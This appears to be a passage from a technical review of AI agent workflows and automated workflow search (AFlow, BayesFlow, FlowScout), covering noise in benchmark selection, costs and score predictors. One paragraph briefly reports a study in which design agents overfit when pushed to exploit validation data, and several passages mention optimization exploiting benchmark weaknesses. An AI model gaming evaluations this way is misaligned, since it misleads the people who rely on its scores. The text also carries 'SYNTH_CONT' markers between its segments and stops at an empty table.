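In software repair, which approach does better can change as models improve. *Agentless* (2024) describes a fixed pipeline that finds the code to change, writes possible repairs and tests them. The model never chooses a tool or plans the next stage. At the time, this pipeline had the best result of any open-source system on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults, at low cost. According to the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), Agentless with GPT-4o solved 38.8% of problems on the related SWE-bench Verified, while SWE-agent, which uses an agent loop, solved 23.2%.

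Later models did much better with simple loops. mini-SWE-agent, a loop of about 100 lines of Python, solved 52.8% of the tasks with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 76.8% with Claude Opus 4.5. These scores show that a very good coding agent no longer needs a fixed sequence of stages. We can't tell from them how Agentless would do with the same models, because all the systems that the survey compares on Opus 4 and 4.5 use loops.

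One explanation is that a pipeline like Agentless makes up for things a model does badly, such as deciding which file to read next. Once a model does them well, the fixed stages help less and still prevent it from going back to another file. A simple agent loop can benefit from a better model without a redesign.

Agents have made similar progress on office tasks. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) tested 24 models on 690 tasks involving email, calendars and customer records. Each model ran in a loop with 26 tools and up to 20 steps per task. The best agent in 2024, which used GPT-4, had completed 43% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 completed 97.7% in June 2026, while harmful actions, such as emailing the wrong person, fell from 26% of tasks to 1.9%.

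Part of the rise in completion comes from corrections to the benchmark. When Styles and Miller retested GPT-4, it scored 49% on the old version and 57% on the corrected one, so it is fairer to measure the rise from 57%. The tasks and answers have also been public since 2024, so newer models may have seen them in training.

The 2024 agents often failed because they wrote tool calls in the wrong format. Current models send each call as a typed object, and constrained decoding makes it fit the tool's schema. Agent loops therefore now have one of the main protections of a typed workflow, though the model still chooses the steps. Code could prevent some of the remaining errors. For example, most of the search tools return at most five results, and a model sometimes treated the first five as a complete list. A programmer who knew about the limit could write a workflow that keeps searching until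 it has every result.

### Tasks for which nobody wrote a workflow

Some of the most impressive recent results come from tasks where agents choose their own steps. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can build AI systems, for example by training a language model before a deadline. The systems Claude Opus 5.5 built matched or beat those built by people.

Opus 5.5 measured the hardware's speed before choosing a model size, and started its main pre-training run after 44 minutes. It also tied the learning rate (how much each update changes the model) to elapsed time, so that it would reach zero before time ran out. A person could write a workflow based on this run, but some of the agent's choices depended on measurements it had to make first.

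On ordinary business procedures, agent loops can also do better than workflows that a model writes in advance. *AgentOrch* (Liu, Huang et al., 2026) found that choosing each step during the run was more accurate for every model tested, although the lead narrowed to 8.5 points with Claude Opus 5. This result depends on how well models write workflows, and a workflow written by an expert might do better.

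A loop also has practical advantages. *Beyond Generalist LLMs* (2026) points out that a customer may correct an earlier answer halfway through a conversation, which forces the system to change its plan. It adds that experts who can't program may find a prompt easier to edit than a graph.

### Combining fixed steps with free choice

Many companies now decide how much freedom to give the model at each step. In the earlier version of Salesforce's Agentforce, the model chose every action, and even a simple conversation needed at least three model calls. Since February 2026, designers have been able to use a language called Agent Script to mark which instructions run as code and which go to the model.

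For a bank transfer, the model can talk to the customer and explain the options, but code checks the accounts, the amount and the transfer limit. The tool that moves the money appears in the model's list of tools only after those checks pass. The designer still has to remove it after the transfer, or the model might call it repeatedly. Salesforce explains why this design should make agents more predictable but gives no before-and-after measurements. Microsoft similarly advises developers to define the graph themselves when they know the process, and to let agents work inside it.

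*Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (2026) describes a system that uses agents to improve recommendation systems. It originally followed a fixed sequence for reading research, checking proposals and repairing them, but new kinds of research often required another branch in the code. The engineers then let the agent choose the steps and kept permissions, budgets and output checks in code.

The freer agent had new problems. It could keep reading without settling on a proposal, or reopen a broad investigation after a small comment from the reviewer. The engineers then brought back a little structure by requiring the agent to submit a complete proposal first and then address only the problem blocking approval.

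A system can also start with an agent loop and turn successful runs into workflows. *Progressive Crystallization* (2026) describes this approach for IT operations. An agent explores a new kind of problem, and once a solution has proved reliable, the system extracts a workflow from the traces. A run uses 10,000 to 50,000 tokens when agents direct the work, and 1,000 to 5,000 when the steps are fixed and only some of them call a model. If the whole solution can run as ordinary code, it uses no tokens.

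## Why is workflow structure hard to discover automatically?

In the maths workflow, a person decided that a rationale should come first and an Expression second. Lin and colleagues say a limitation of their method is that someone has to design the intermediate types and the connections between steps by hand. They suggest automating this by training a higher-level model to write the graph of a TAC from a task description, which they think is feasible. The graph is itself a typed object, so software can check it against a schema just as it checks an Expression. They leave this proposal to future work and report no experiment on it.

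A type check would still accept many graphs that run without errors but give wrong answers, so the hard part is finding a graph that works well.

### The problem as an optimization

Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AFlow*, state the problem as a search. A workflow W consists of model calls and the code that connects them, and each call has a model, a temperature, a prompt and an output format. The goal is the W with the highest score on the task. Yue and colleagues also subtract the cost of running it. For a task-level workflow, their objective reduces to choosing W to maximize

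J(W) = E[R(τ; x) − λC(τ)]

Here x is a question from the task, τ is the trace of one run, R is the quality of the result and C is the cost. E is the average over questions and the randomness of the model's replies. The number λ sets how much quality is worth giving up to save money.

Suppose one workflow is right 80% of the time and costs $0.02 per question, and another is right 83% of the time and costs $0.05. If a right answer is worth $1, then λ = 1 and both workflows score 0.78. If a right answer is worth $10, then λ = 0.1 and the more expensive workflow scores higher, 0.825 to 0.798. The best structure therefore depends on how much a right answer is worth, which is rarely included in a task description.

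*Difficulty-Aware Agentic Orchestration for Query-Specific Multi-Agent Workflows* (2025) replaces the single W with a probability distribution over workflows for each query. The goal is to find the distribution with the highest average utility minus weighted cost.

It may also be a mistake to search for a single best workflow. *Designing Agentic AI Workflow Portfolios under Imperfect Selection and Compute Cost* (Abdolmaleki, Jasin and Wang, 2026) points out that a workflow with a low average score can still solve cases that the best one misses. The paper uses portfolios, in which several workflows answer each question and a selector chooses among the answers. On three datasets, this raised accuracy by 3.1, 7.5 and 0.9 points over the best single workflow. We can treat a portfolio as one large workflow and keep the formula for J, but there are far more possible portfolios to search than single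 workflows.

### How many workflows there are

Even a few steps allow a huge number of structures. If the graph has no cycles, two steps A and B can be connected in three ways: A feeds B, B feeds A, or neither feeds the other. The number of possible graphs then grows very quickly:

| Steps | Possible graphs without cycles |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 25 |
| 4 | 543 |
| 5 | 29,281 |
| 6 | 3,781,503 |

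Many of these graphs are useless, for example because they leave a step unconnected. But the count leaves out loops, branches and every setting inside the steps. If each of six steps can use one of three models and one of ten prompts, each graph has 30^6 (729 million) versions.

Testing every possible workflow would be too expensive. *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* (Cadet, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports tens of thousands of workflows run on logic puzzles with small, cheap models, at an average of $0.0064 per puzzle. At that price, trying every six-step graph on 20 puzzles would cost about $484,000, even with only one choice of prompts and models for each graph.

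The number of possible workflows matters less if good ones are common. Suppose a program proposes workflows independently at random. If one in ten is good enough, 29 proposals give a 95% chance of finding one. If one in a thousand is good enough, it takes 2,995. *ADIAS* (2026) warns that useful designs may be extremely sparse among arbitrary changes to an agent's code. Cadet and colleagues found that most workflow programs a model writes from scratch, without constraints, have syntax errors or useless prompts. They therefore limited the search to combinations of six ready-made patterns, such as a debate between several model calls. With that restriction, only 3.0% of the workflows had invalid syntax, but the search can't find any design that the six patterns can't express.

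### Choosing a winner by luck

A search also has to recognise a good workflow when it finds one, and test scores are noisy. Zhang and colleagues set aside a random 20% of each dataset for validation. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, that would be 33 problems. If a workflow's true accuracy is 80%, its score on 33 problems has a standard error of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 33) ≈ 0.07

or 7 percentage points. Now suppose a search tests 20 workflows that are all equally good. The highest of 20 independent scores lies on average 1.87 standard errors above the true value, so the winner looks about 13 points better than it is.

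This is a high-end illustration because all the candidates are tested on the same problems. An easy set of problems raises every score without favoring any one workflow. If half of the variance came from such shared luck, the winner's expected advantage would fall to about 9 points.

Noise can also hide a real improvement. If one of the 20 workflows really is 5 points better than the others, and the scores are independent, it comes first only about one time in seven. Reliably telling 80% from 85% takes about 900 problems per workflow, by the usual standard of a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of a miss.

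To reduce noise, Zhang and colleagues run each candidate several times. This averages out the randomness of the model's replies, but not the luck in which problems ended up in the validation set. They also keep only the validation problems on which a blank starting workflow's scores varied a lot between runs. Dropping problems that every candidate passes or fails saves money, but it leaves fewer problems, and a score on them no longer estimates accuracy on the whole task.

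Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, prove a guarantee for this kind of selection. In their procedure, a language model proposes k programs from training examples, and the program with the fewest errors on m separate validation examples wins. Suppose k is large enough that the proposals very probably include a program with an error rate of at most ε. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the winner's true error rate is at most

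ε + 2√(ln(4k/δ) / 2m)

The theorem covers programs that answer yes or no, but the validation part of the argument requires only independent right-or-wrong scores, so it should carry over to workflows. With 20 candidates, 33 problems and δ = 0.05, the second term is 67 percentage points, which is too large to be a useful guarantee. Reducing it to 5 points takes about 5,900 problems. The number of candidates matters much less because it appears inside a logarithm, so reaching 5 points with 2,000 candidates takes only about 9,600 problems.

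The theorem also requires the model to propose programs without seeing any validation results. Zhang and colleagues' search breaks this condition because the model sees earlier scores and logs from the validation problems before it writes the next workflow.

In practice, such searches may overfit less than the theory allows. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) studied agents that design ways to train machine-learning models, and found only small gaps between validation and held-out scores on all eight datasets. The agents did nearly as well when told only whether each new attempt was an improvement. But they overfit when the researchers gave them direct access to the validation data and pushed them to exploit it. These agents were searching for training methods, so the result is encouraging for workflow search but doesn't show that it would overfit as little.

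### Which change helped?

Suppose a search adds a checking step to the maths workflow, rewrites a prompt and switches to a better model, and the score rises by 6 points. Any of the three changes could be responsible, or the workflow may have improved only because it now makes more model calls. Fully separating the effects of three changes requires testing all eight combinations, and ten changes would require 1,024. Each test is subject to the same noise as before. This problem is called structural credit assignment, and Yue and colleagues consider it the hardest methodological problem in the field.

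Structure and prompts also affect each other. *MAS-PromptBench* (2026) applied one prompt optimizer to several arrangements of agents on API-Bank, a test of tool use. The optimizer raised the score of a sequential arrangement by 9.0 points and lowered that of a centralized one by 5.0. If the centralized arrangement had started 10 points ahead, it would have finished 4 points behind. A search that picks the structure first and tunes the prompts later can therefore pick the wrong structure. *HierFlow* (2026) searches for a structure separately from the code that implements it, and predicts that its advantage will shrink when structure and code depend strongly on each other.

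The effect can be even larger when the steps have trainable weights. Training nearly doubled the MGSM score of Lin and colleagues' workflow with Gemma 2 27B, so a search that compared untrained workflows would probably have rejected it. To compare workflows fairly, the search would have to train each one before scoring it, which takes far more compute.

Cadet and colleagues analysed 28,568 workflows from completed searches on 26 kinds of puzzle to find out what makes a workflow good. They fitted statistical models that predict a workflow's score from features of its code. Features of the graph alone, such as which pattern comes first, explained 52% of the variation in scores on searches not used to fit the models. Adding features of the prompts, such as their length, raised this to 64%. Prompts and structure therefore both help predict the score, but this doesn't show that they cause it.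 One edit in these searches could change both the graph and the prompts, and Cadet and colleagues don't claim that length itself makes a prompt better. For half of the kinds of puzzle, the features predicted scores too poorly to justify further analysis.

### No gradient through structure

TACSTaR trains the adaptors inside a fixed workflow by following a gradient. The workflow's structure can't be trained this way directly, because a connection between two steps is either present or absent and can't be adjusted slightly, the way a weight can be changed from 0.50 to 0.51. The gradient for the second call's adaptor can make a correct Expression more likely, but it contains no information about whether adding a third call would help.

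*Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026) makes a broader point: systems that combine different kinds of components are not differentiable, which prevents gradient-based training of the whole. This is true of the workflow itself, but there is a way around it. A generator can assign each structure a probability P(W), and these probabilities can change smoothly. The gradient of the average score is then

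∇E[J(W)] = E[J(W) ∇log P(W)]

Researchers can train a workflow generator by sampling workflows, running them and making the high-scoring ones more likely, much as GRPO does with a model's outputs. But the estimated update depends entirely on the sampled workflows and their noisy scores. If the generator almost never proposes a checking step, training provides almost no evidence that one would help.

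Even a gradient wouldn't guarantee success. Singhal and colleagues tested a rule that depends on whether the number of ones in ten unknown positions of a 100-bit string is odd or even. Networks trained by gradient descent on 100,000 examples did no better than chance on new strings. Given only 200 examples, GPT-5-Thinking with tools proposed up to five short programs, and the best one was right every time. The smaller Qwen3-30B, without tools, stayed near chance in the same procedure. So a search over programs can succeed where gradient descent fails, if something proposes the right program early.

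### What the task description leaves out

The task description "Solve maths word problems" doesn't specify what a system should do when a question leaves out the price of a car wash. The system could report an error, look up a typical price or ask the user, and each choice needs a different workflow. A person designing the workflow would probably ask which was wanted. An automatic search has only the description, the examples and the scoring rule, so it will choose whichever option scores best.

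Adding examples narrows the choice but doesn't remove it. If every answer in the sample is a whole number of dollars, a workflow that rounds to the nearest dollar gets full marks but fails when an answer includes cents. Yue and colleagues warn that optimization will exploit such weaknesses in a benchmark. They also describe RobustFlow, a method that trains a workflow generator to produce similar structures for requests that mean the same thing in different words. This makes the generator more consistent, but it can't supply a requirement that nobody stated, so the generator may make the same wrong guess each time.

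Intermediate types are even harder to infer from examples. The training data for the maths workflow contain questions and answers, but nothing to suggest that an Expression should exist in between. Someone had to realise that arithmetic is a good step to hand from the model to ordinary code. The type's definition also matters. Lin and colleagues' Expression can represent what a car wash costs per year, but not which of two shops is cheaper, because it has no comparison. A search limited to this type could try every possible connection without finding a good workflow for the question about shops.

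A search could also invent types, but it could try an unlimited number of fields and nested objects. A new type is also useful only if one step produces it and another uses it. The closest work that Yue and colleagues describe is A²Flow, which derives reusable steps from demonstrations, groups similar ones, and then searches for workflows built from them. Yue and colleagues think the choice of building blocks often matters as much as the search algorithm.

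### How types shrink the search

Once somebody has chosen the types, type checking can rule out most workflows before any model call. Suppose a search builds chains of four steps from a library of six, and may use a step more than once. That gives 6^4 = 1,296 possible chains. If each step's output has a type that only two of the six steps accept, there are six choices for the first step and two for each later one, so only 6 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 chains remain. The reduction is greater for longer chains. With eight steps, the number falls from 1,679,616 to 768.

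The declared input and output of the whole workflow further reduce the number of possible chains. In the maths example, the first step must accept a question and the last must return an answer. If only one of the six steps accepts a question, at most eight of the 48 chains remain.

If every step takes in text and returns text, all 1,296 chains pass the type check, including one that sends a finished answer to a step meant for a rationale. More detailed types rule out more chains, but a type that is too strict can also rule out the best workflow. If the calculator step accepts only an Expression, the search will never try a chain that passes it a short program instead.

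### What carries over from program synthesis

Programming-language researchers have long used types in this way to write ordinary programs automatically. In type-directed program synthesis, the user gives the type of the program they want, and the software builds it from a library of functions, dropping any partial program whose types can't fit. Some systems use types that include logical conditions. In Synquid, which Nadia Polikarpova and colleagues presented in 2016, the user can ask for a function that takes a list and returns a sorted list with the same elements. Any program with this type sorts correctly, so the type check replaces much of the testing.

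The same pruning works for workflows with model calls. If a step needs an Expression and the step before it returns a date, the chain will fail whatever the model writes, so the search can drop it without running it.

The guarantee of correctness doesn't carry over to these workflows, because a model step's type specifies only the form of its output. A well-typed workflow still needs testing, and it may not finish if a model's reply can't be parsed.

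Testing also gives weaker evidence about workflows than about ordinary programs. One wrong output proves an ordinary program faulty, so a synthesizer can discard it at once. But a workflow that fails on one question may still be right 95% of the time and be the best one available. Synthesizers also save work by treating two programs as the same if they agree on every example. Two runs of the same workflow can disagree, so a search would have to compare success rates, which takes many more runs.

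### Formal results

There seems to be no published proof that discovering a workflow's structure is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm. Similar-sounding results concern other problems. *Astraea* (2025) proves that scheduling the work of language-model agents is NP-hard, but scheduling means deciding when to run steps whose dependencies are already known. *On Complexity of Verifying Nested Workflows* proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether an existing design for a conventional workflow with certain extra constraints can be carried out.

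A search needs assumptions about where good workflows are likely to be found. If exactly one of N workflows is good and the scores of the others don't help locate it, any method has to test about half of them on average. For six-step graphs, that is 1.9 million tests. Practical methods rely on similar workflows having similar scores, or on a model that can already roughly predict what a good workflow looks like.

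The closest positive result is a proof by Abdolmaleki and colleagues that, under a weak condition, one can find a near-optimal solution to a relaxed version of their portfolio problem without listing every workflow. The method makes a polynomial number of calls to an oracle, a procedure that takes a weight for each task and returns the workflow with the best weighted accuracy after costs. Each call is itself a discovery problem, so the theorem shows how to build a good portfolio if one can already find good workflows. In practice, a language model or a team of engineers might serve as the oracle, but neither is guaranteed to find the best workflow.

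Much more can be done when the workflow's structure is already fixed. For example, *Toward Reliable Design of LLM-Enabled Agentic Workflows* (2026) derives exact formulas for dividing a time or money budget among the steps of a sequential workflow, given a model of how each step's quality improves with more computation.

Theory about how many examples a search needs is just as incomplete. Singhal and colleagues explain that, for short programs, the number of examples needed grows only in proportion to the program's length, while the number of programs to check grows exponentially. With ten symbols and a length of 20, there are already 10^20 candidates. For prompts, *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) notes that the number of possible texts is so large that standard bounds can guarantee nothing on a small sample without good prior information about which prompts are likely to work. Yue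 and colleagues say that the field still lacks a theory of how many examples a search needs as it gets more freedom to change the structure.

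## How do search methods look for a good workflow?

Task-level search methods use a language model to suggest workflows to test, so they can test dozens of candidates instead of millions. AFlow, which Zhang and colleagues built in 2024, starts from a workflow with a single model call and improves it over at most 20 rounds. In each round, it picks a workflow it has already tested, has a model edit the code, runs the new version on validation problems and records the score.

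### From game trees to workflow trees

AFlow adapts Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play board games. In a game, each node of the tree is a position and each branch is a move. The search runs in rounds, each with four stages. In selection, the program walks down the tree from the current position, preferring moves that have done well or that it has rarely tried. In expansion, it adds a new position at the end of that path. In simulation, it plays the game to the end from the new position, often with random moves. In backpropagation, it updates the average result for every position on the path. Over many rounds, the program spends most of its time on promising moves but still tries others occasionally.

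In AFlow's tree, each node is a complete workflow and each branch is an edit. The simulation step runs the workflow on real problems. AFlow doesn't keep running averages along the path, so a workflow's chance of selection depends only on its own score, not on its descendants' scores.

### One search on hard maths problems

Zhang and colleagues published the tree from a search on 617 of the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet edited the workflows and GPT-4o-mini ran them. The starting workflow, a single model call, scored 48.7% on the validation problems.

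To choose which workflow to edit next, AFlow considers the three best so far and the starting one. It selects workflow i with probability

P(i) = λ/n + (1 − λ) · exp(α(s_i − s_max)) / Σ_j exp(α(s_j − s_max))

where n is the number of candidates, s_i is the score of workflow i and s_max is the highest score. The first term gives every candidate the same chance, and the second favours high scores. Late in this search, the candidates had scores of 55.1%, 53.8%, 53.1% and 48.7%. With λ = 0.2 and α = 0.4, their chances would be 43%, 27%, 22% and 8%. The paper's appendix swaps the two values, which would lower the leader's chance to 32% and double the starting workflow's to 16%. These figures treat the scores as percentages. If the formula used fractions such as 0.551, all four chances would be about 25% and the scores would hardly matter.

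Claude then receives the selected workflow's code, the edits it has already tried on that workflow, their effects on the score, and a log of wrong answers. It makes one change, such as adding a step or rewriting a prompt. In round 2, Claude added a step called Programmer, in which a model writes Python code and the computer runs it. AFlow ran the new workflow five times on the validation problems, and the score rose to 52.4%. AFlow recorded the edit as a success, so Claude would see that record the next time it edited the starting workflow.

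Round 3 added an "ensemble" step, which compares several solutions and picks the most consistent one, and the score rose to 52.8%. Round 5 added a detailed step-by-step solution to the ones being compared, and the score reached 55.1%. No later workflow in the tree did better. At least three scored zero, probably because their code failed to run.

The published scores are consistent with 119 problems run five times each, or 595 answers. If so, round 3 got two more answers right than round 2. Claude also made almost the same edit to the round 2 workflow three times, each time describing it as adding an ensemble step, and the resulting workflows scored 52.8%, 52.4% and 47.2%. The search can therefore record an edit as a success or a failure because of the edit's exact wording or luck.

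The overall gain still carried over to new problems. On the MATH test set, AFlow's workflow scored 56.2%, compared with 48.6% for a direct call to the same model. Across six benchmarks in maths, programming and question answering, AFlow averaged 80.3%, compared with 72.8% for a direct call and 76.0% for the best hand-designed method, which takes a vote over five answers. Zhang and colleagues report the lead over hand-designed methods as 5.7% in relative terms, which is 4.3 percentage points. These averages don't show how much of that lead comes from the workflow's structure.

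### Earlier designs

ADAS (Automated Design of Agentic Systems) also has a model write workflows as code and uses a task score as feedback. It keeps every design in an archive and puts the whole archive, with the scores, into the next prompt. Zhang and colleagues argue that this gives the model too much irrelevant code as the archive grows. AFlow shows the model only the history of the workflow it is about to edit.

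AFlow reran ADAS for 30 rounds, using the same models for both methods. ADAS averaged 67.2%, lower than a direct call. On HotPotQA, it scored 64.5%, compared with 68.1% for a direct call. Its best workflow for that benchmark used 14 model calls. Three "experts" answered the question, then revised their answers twice, each time after a "knowledge retrieval" step and a check of the result. A last call combined everything. In the published code, the "knowledge retrieval" step was an ordinary model call with no database.

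GPTSwarm searches over graphs instead of code. It gives each possible edge between steps a probability, samples graphs, runs them and makes the edges in high-scoring graphs more likely. Suppose an edge appears in half of the sampled graphs, independently of the others. If the graphs average 80% with it and 70% without it, the expected update to the edge's parameter is proportional to 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.80 − 0.70) = 0.025, so the edge becomes more likely. The feedback is again a task score, but no model reads the logs to find out why a graph failed. GPTSwarm can also tune each step's prompt.

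MaAS learns a probability distribution over workflows, called an agentic supernet, and samples a workflow from it for each question, so a hard question can get a longer workflow than an easy one. Yue and colleagues therefore class MaAS as dynamic, while ADAS and AFlow each produce one static workflow for the whole task. MaAS's training rewards good answers and penalizes cost. Yue and colleagues note that the ADAS objective has no cost term, so a workflow with two calls scores no better than an equally accurate one with 14.

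### Sampling workflows instead of climbing

Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *BayesFlow*, treat the search as a problem in Bayesian statistics. They start with a prior, p(s), which is the probability that the optimizer model would write workflow s unprompted by any results. They combine it with the workflow's validation accuracy R(s), a number from 0 to 1, to get the posterior:

q(s) ∝ p(s) · exp(R(s))

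The aim is to draw many workflows from q, which should give a more varied set than searching for a single best workflow. But the formula favours good workflows only mildly. A workflow with 80% accuracy gets exp(0.3) = 1.35 times as much extra weight as one with 50%. If the accuracies of the model's own proposals are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points, sampling exactly from q raises their average accuracy by only 1 point.

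BayesFlow writes its workflows one step at a time and keeps a pool of unfinished ones. In each round, it does the following:

1. It adds one step to every unfinished workflow in the pool.
2. It completes each of them in several ways and runs the results on the validation problems. The average of exp(R) becomes the unfinished workflow's weight. This look-ahead is necessary because nobody can score half a workflow.
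3. A "refiner" picks one of the three best complete workflows, makes a single edit and adds the result to the pool. It does this several times.
4. It draws the next pool at random in proportion to the weights, which copies promising beginnings and drops weak ones.

Yuan and colleagues prove that, without the refiner, the samples approach q as the pool grows. Their published algorithm doesn't seem to have this property for workflows with more than one step. It applies the full look-ahead weight in every round without dividing out the weight from the round before, so the early steps count several times. This favours high-scoring beginnings more strongly than the formula does, which may well help in practice. The experiments use the refiner, so the proof wouldn't cover them anyway. BayesFlow returns the workflow with the highest validation score, so it can still pick one that scored well by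 luck. This risk may be greater than in AFlow, because BayesFlow runs each candidate once instead of five times.

The experiments covered six benchmarks in maths, question answering and expert knowledge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the workflows, and one of two other models ran them. These are the average scores:

| Method | Run with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Run with Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct call | 60.9% | 27.4% |
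| One call with reasoning | 68.0% | 41.8% |
| MaAS | 72.6% | 54.9% |
| ADAS | 73.1% | 56.6% |
| AFlow | 76.2% | 59.9% |
| BayesFlow | 80.8% | 63.4% |

ADAS does better than a direct call here, unlike in the AFlow study, and slightly better than the newer MaAS. But the single-call scores look too low. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a vote over three answers scored 21.8% on HotPotQA, less than half the score of one answer with reasoning, which suggests that the scoring rejected many answers for their format. The largest gain that Yuan and colleagues report over direct prompting, 65 points, is on grade-school maths with Qwen, where asking the model to reason was enough to gain all 65 points.

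BayesFlow's lead over AFlow also needs a correction, because AFlow sometimes failed to produce a working workflow for HotPotQA, so its score there varied by 18 points between runs. Without that benchmark, the lead with Claude 3.7 Sonnet shrinks from 4.6 points to 2.8. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, BayesFlow scored 85.0% and AFlow 75.5%. Zhang and colleagues reported 83.4% for AFlow on MBPP with the weaker GPT-4o-mini, so the rerun may understate AFlow's performance.

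There is some evidence that BayesFlow finds a better set of workflows, not just a better top one. Yuan and colleagues took the top eight workflows from each method and ran them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 100 MATH problems. BayesFlow's eight averaged 71% and AFlow's averaged 47%. For 86% of the problems, at least one of BayesFlow's eight found the solution, compared with 81% for AFlow's. Varying the balance between look-ahead and refinement made little difference to BayesFlow's scores, so it is hard to tell which matters more.

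### Starting from records of solved tasks

AFlow and BayesFlow start from scratch and learn from scores, while *FlowScout* starts from records of solved tasks, each containing the request, the correct result and a log of the tools used. PM4Py, software for analysing business processes, finds the most common pattern in the logs, including repeated calls and alternative paths. FlowScout turns this pattern into a graph with empty slots for tools, then adds a model call at the start to plan and another at the end to write the answer. When the workflow runs, a model picks a tool for each slot and fills in its inputs.

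A tree search then improves this graph. Unlike AFlow, FlowScout keeps visit counts and running averages, and chooses between the children of a node by

Score = Q + λ √(ln(C + 1) / (c + 1))

where Q is the child's average reward, c is the number of visits to the child and C is the number of visits to its parent. Suppose the parent has 10 visits. One child averages 0.70 over six visits and another averages 0.65 over two. With λ = 0.5, the scores are 0.99 and 1.10, so the search explores the less familiar child. With λ = 0.1, they are 0.76 and 0.74, and it goes back to the better one. FlowScout lowers λ as the search goes on.

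The reward is the average of a tool correctness score and an execution score. Tool correctness compares the workflow's tool calls with those in the log. If the log has three calls and the workflow makes four, two of which match in the right order, the score is 2/4. For the execution score, a model compares the final answer with the correct one. A model also reads what happened at each step, so it can link a failure to a particular tool slot or prompt before proposing an edit.

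The experiments used requests about finance, sports, travel and weather from ToolBench, a benchmark built on real online services. GPT-4o edited the workflows and GPT-4o-mini ran them.

| Method | Tool correctness | Execution score | Seconds per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 0.39 | 0.63 | 11.4 |
| AFlow | No tool calls | 0.62 | 18.4 |
| FlowScout | 0.75 | 0.74 | 22.8 |

FlowScout's workflows were better but slower. Its large lead in tool correctness is partly due to the measure, which gives no credit for a different but equally good tool. FlowScout also trained on that measure, while ReAct had no training. The judge for the execution score must have given a lot of credit to answers that only sounded plausible, because AFlow's workflows scored 0.57 on weather requests even though they contained only model calls and couldn't look up weather data.

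On the finance requests, the graph mined from the records had an execution score of 0.21 on its own, a search from an empty graph reached 0.56, and the two together reached 0.73. The finished workflow still scored 0.68 with a new set of similar tools, and 0.72 when either DeepSeek-V3.2 or Qwen3-32B replaced GPT-4o-mini. The requests needed at most six tool calls, so the results don't show whether the method works for longer jobs.

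### What a search costs

Most of the cost of a search comes from running candidate workflows. With 595 answers per workflow, 20 rounds of AFlow on MATH would take about 12,000 runs, and the best workflow makes at least six model calls per run. *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) reports that one AFlow search with the recommended settings cost about $44.

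A search can pay for itself if it lets a cheap model replace an expensive one. On the 131 test problems of HumanEval, DeepSeek-V2.5 with one of AFlow's workflows matched a direct call to GPT-4o and cost $0.03 instead of $0.64. These figures leave out the cost of the search. If the search also cost $44, the workflow would have to run on about 9,500 problems before it saved any money. Changing the model may also require a new search. With GPT-4o-mini, the workflow that AFlow found for DeepSeek-V2.5 scored 90.8%, while the one it found for GPT-4o-mini scored 94.7%.

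Yuan and colleagues say BayesFlow is cheaper than AFlow in most settings because it builds workflows from simple helper functions instead of costly ready-made steps, such as debates between models, and runs each candidate only once. In a search on the expert-knowledge benchmark MMLU-Pro with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the optimizer, AFlow used 38.6 million input tokens and 10.1 million output tokens, while BayesFlow used 5.3 million and 6.6 million. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the optimizer, BayesFlow used fewer input tokens than AFlow but more output tokens (32.4 million against 7.1 million). Providers usually charge several times more for output than for input, so BayesFlow probably cost more in that case.

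FlowScout's search on the finance requests took 15.4 hours. A beam search, which keeps only the three best candidates at each stage, took 38.9 hours and ended with a lower execution score (0.53). To make each search smaller, *HierFlow* splits the task into subtasks and grows a separate small tree for each subtask's code. Each tree starts from a direct attempt at the subtask.

### Predicting a score without running the workflow

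A small neural network can estimate, without any language model calls, whether a workflow will succeed. Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2025) tested graph neural networks for this in *GNNs as Predictors of Agentic Workflow Performances*. Each network turns the prompt for every step into a list of numbers, passes information along the edges of the workflow, and combines the result with a description of the problem to predict success or failure. The training data came from about 600,000 workflow-problem pairs. The workflows came from AFlow and G-Designer, a system that generates communication graphs for agents.

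The predictions were right 78% of the time on average. But the researchers split the pairs at random, and the AFlow data for programming contained only 38 workflows. The test pairs must therefore have included workflows the network had already seen on other problems, whereas a search needs predictions for new ones. When the network trained on workflows from one system and predicted results for the other, accuracy fell to between 48% and 68%. The network did no better when trained on one subject and tested on another.

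Zhang, Hou and colleagues also ran AFlow with a predictor in place of real scores. The search was 125 times faster, but the resulting workflows scored 0.10 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. With random scores, the workflows scored a further 0.11 lower, so the predictor preserved about half of the benefit of real testing. Overall, AFlow's workflows scored about 0.21 higher with real scores than with random ones, although Yuan and colleagues write that methods such as ADAS, GPTSwarm and AFlow often do no better than random sampling.

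*Multi-View Encoders for Performance Prediction in LLM-Based Agentic Workflows* (Trirat, Jeong and Hwang, 2025) gave its predictor the workflow's full code and prompts as well as its graph. This raised average accuracy on the same data to 80.0%, from 78.4% for the best earlier network. When the predictor was trained on AFlow's workflows and tested on G-Designer's, accuracy rose from 59.5% to 62.1%. On AFlow's workflows, the graph component alone reached 83.5% and the full predictor 84.4%, so most of the useful information was in the graph and the text attached to its steps.

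A general language model, GPT-4.1 with five examples in its prompt, was right 63% of the time in a test where the trained predictor was right 85% of the time. Trirat and colleagues calculate that training their predictor costs less than about 120 predictions by Gemini 2.5 Flash, not counting the cost of running workflows to collect the training data. With a tenth of the labels, the predictor's accuracy was still above 73%. A predictor this accurate can't reliably choose between two good workflows, but it could discard weak candidates and leave the rest for real tests, as Trirat and colleagues propose.

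### Workflows that a search can't reach

Every search starts with a language for describing workflows and a set of available steps, and these rule out some workflows before the first test:

| Method | What the search can combine | What it can't reach |
|---|---|---|
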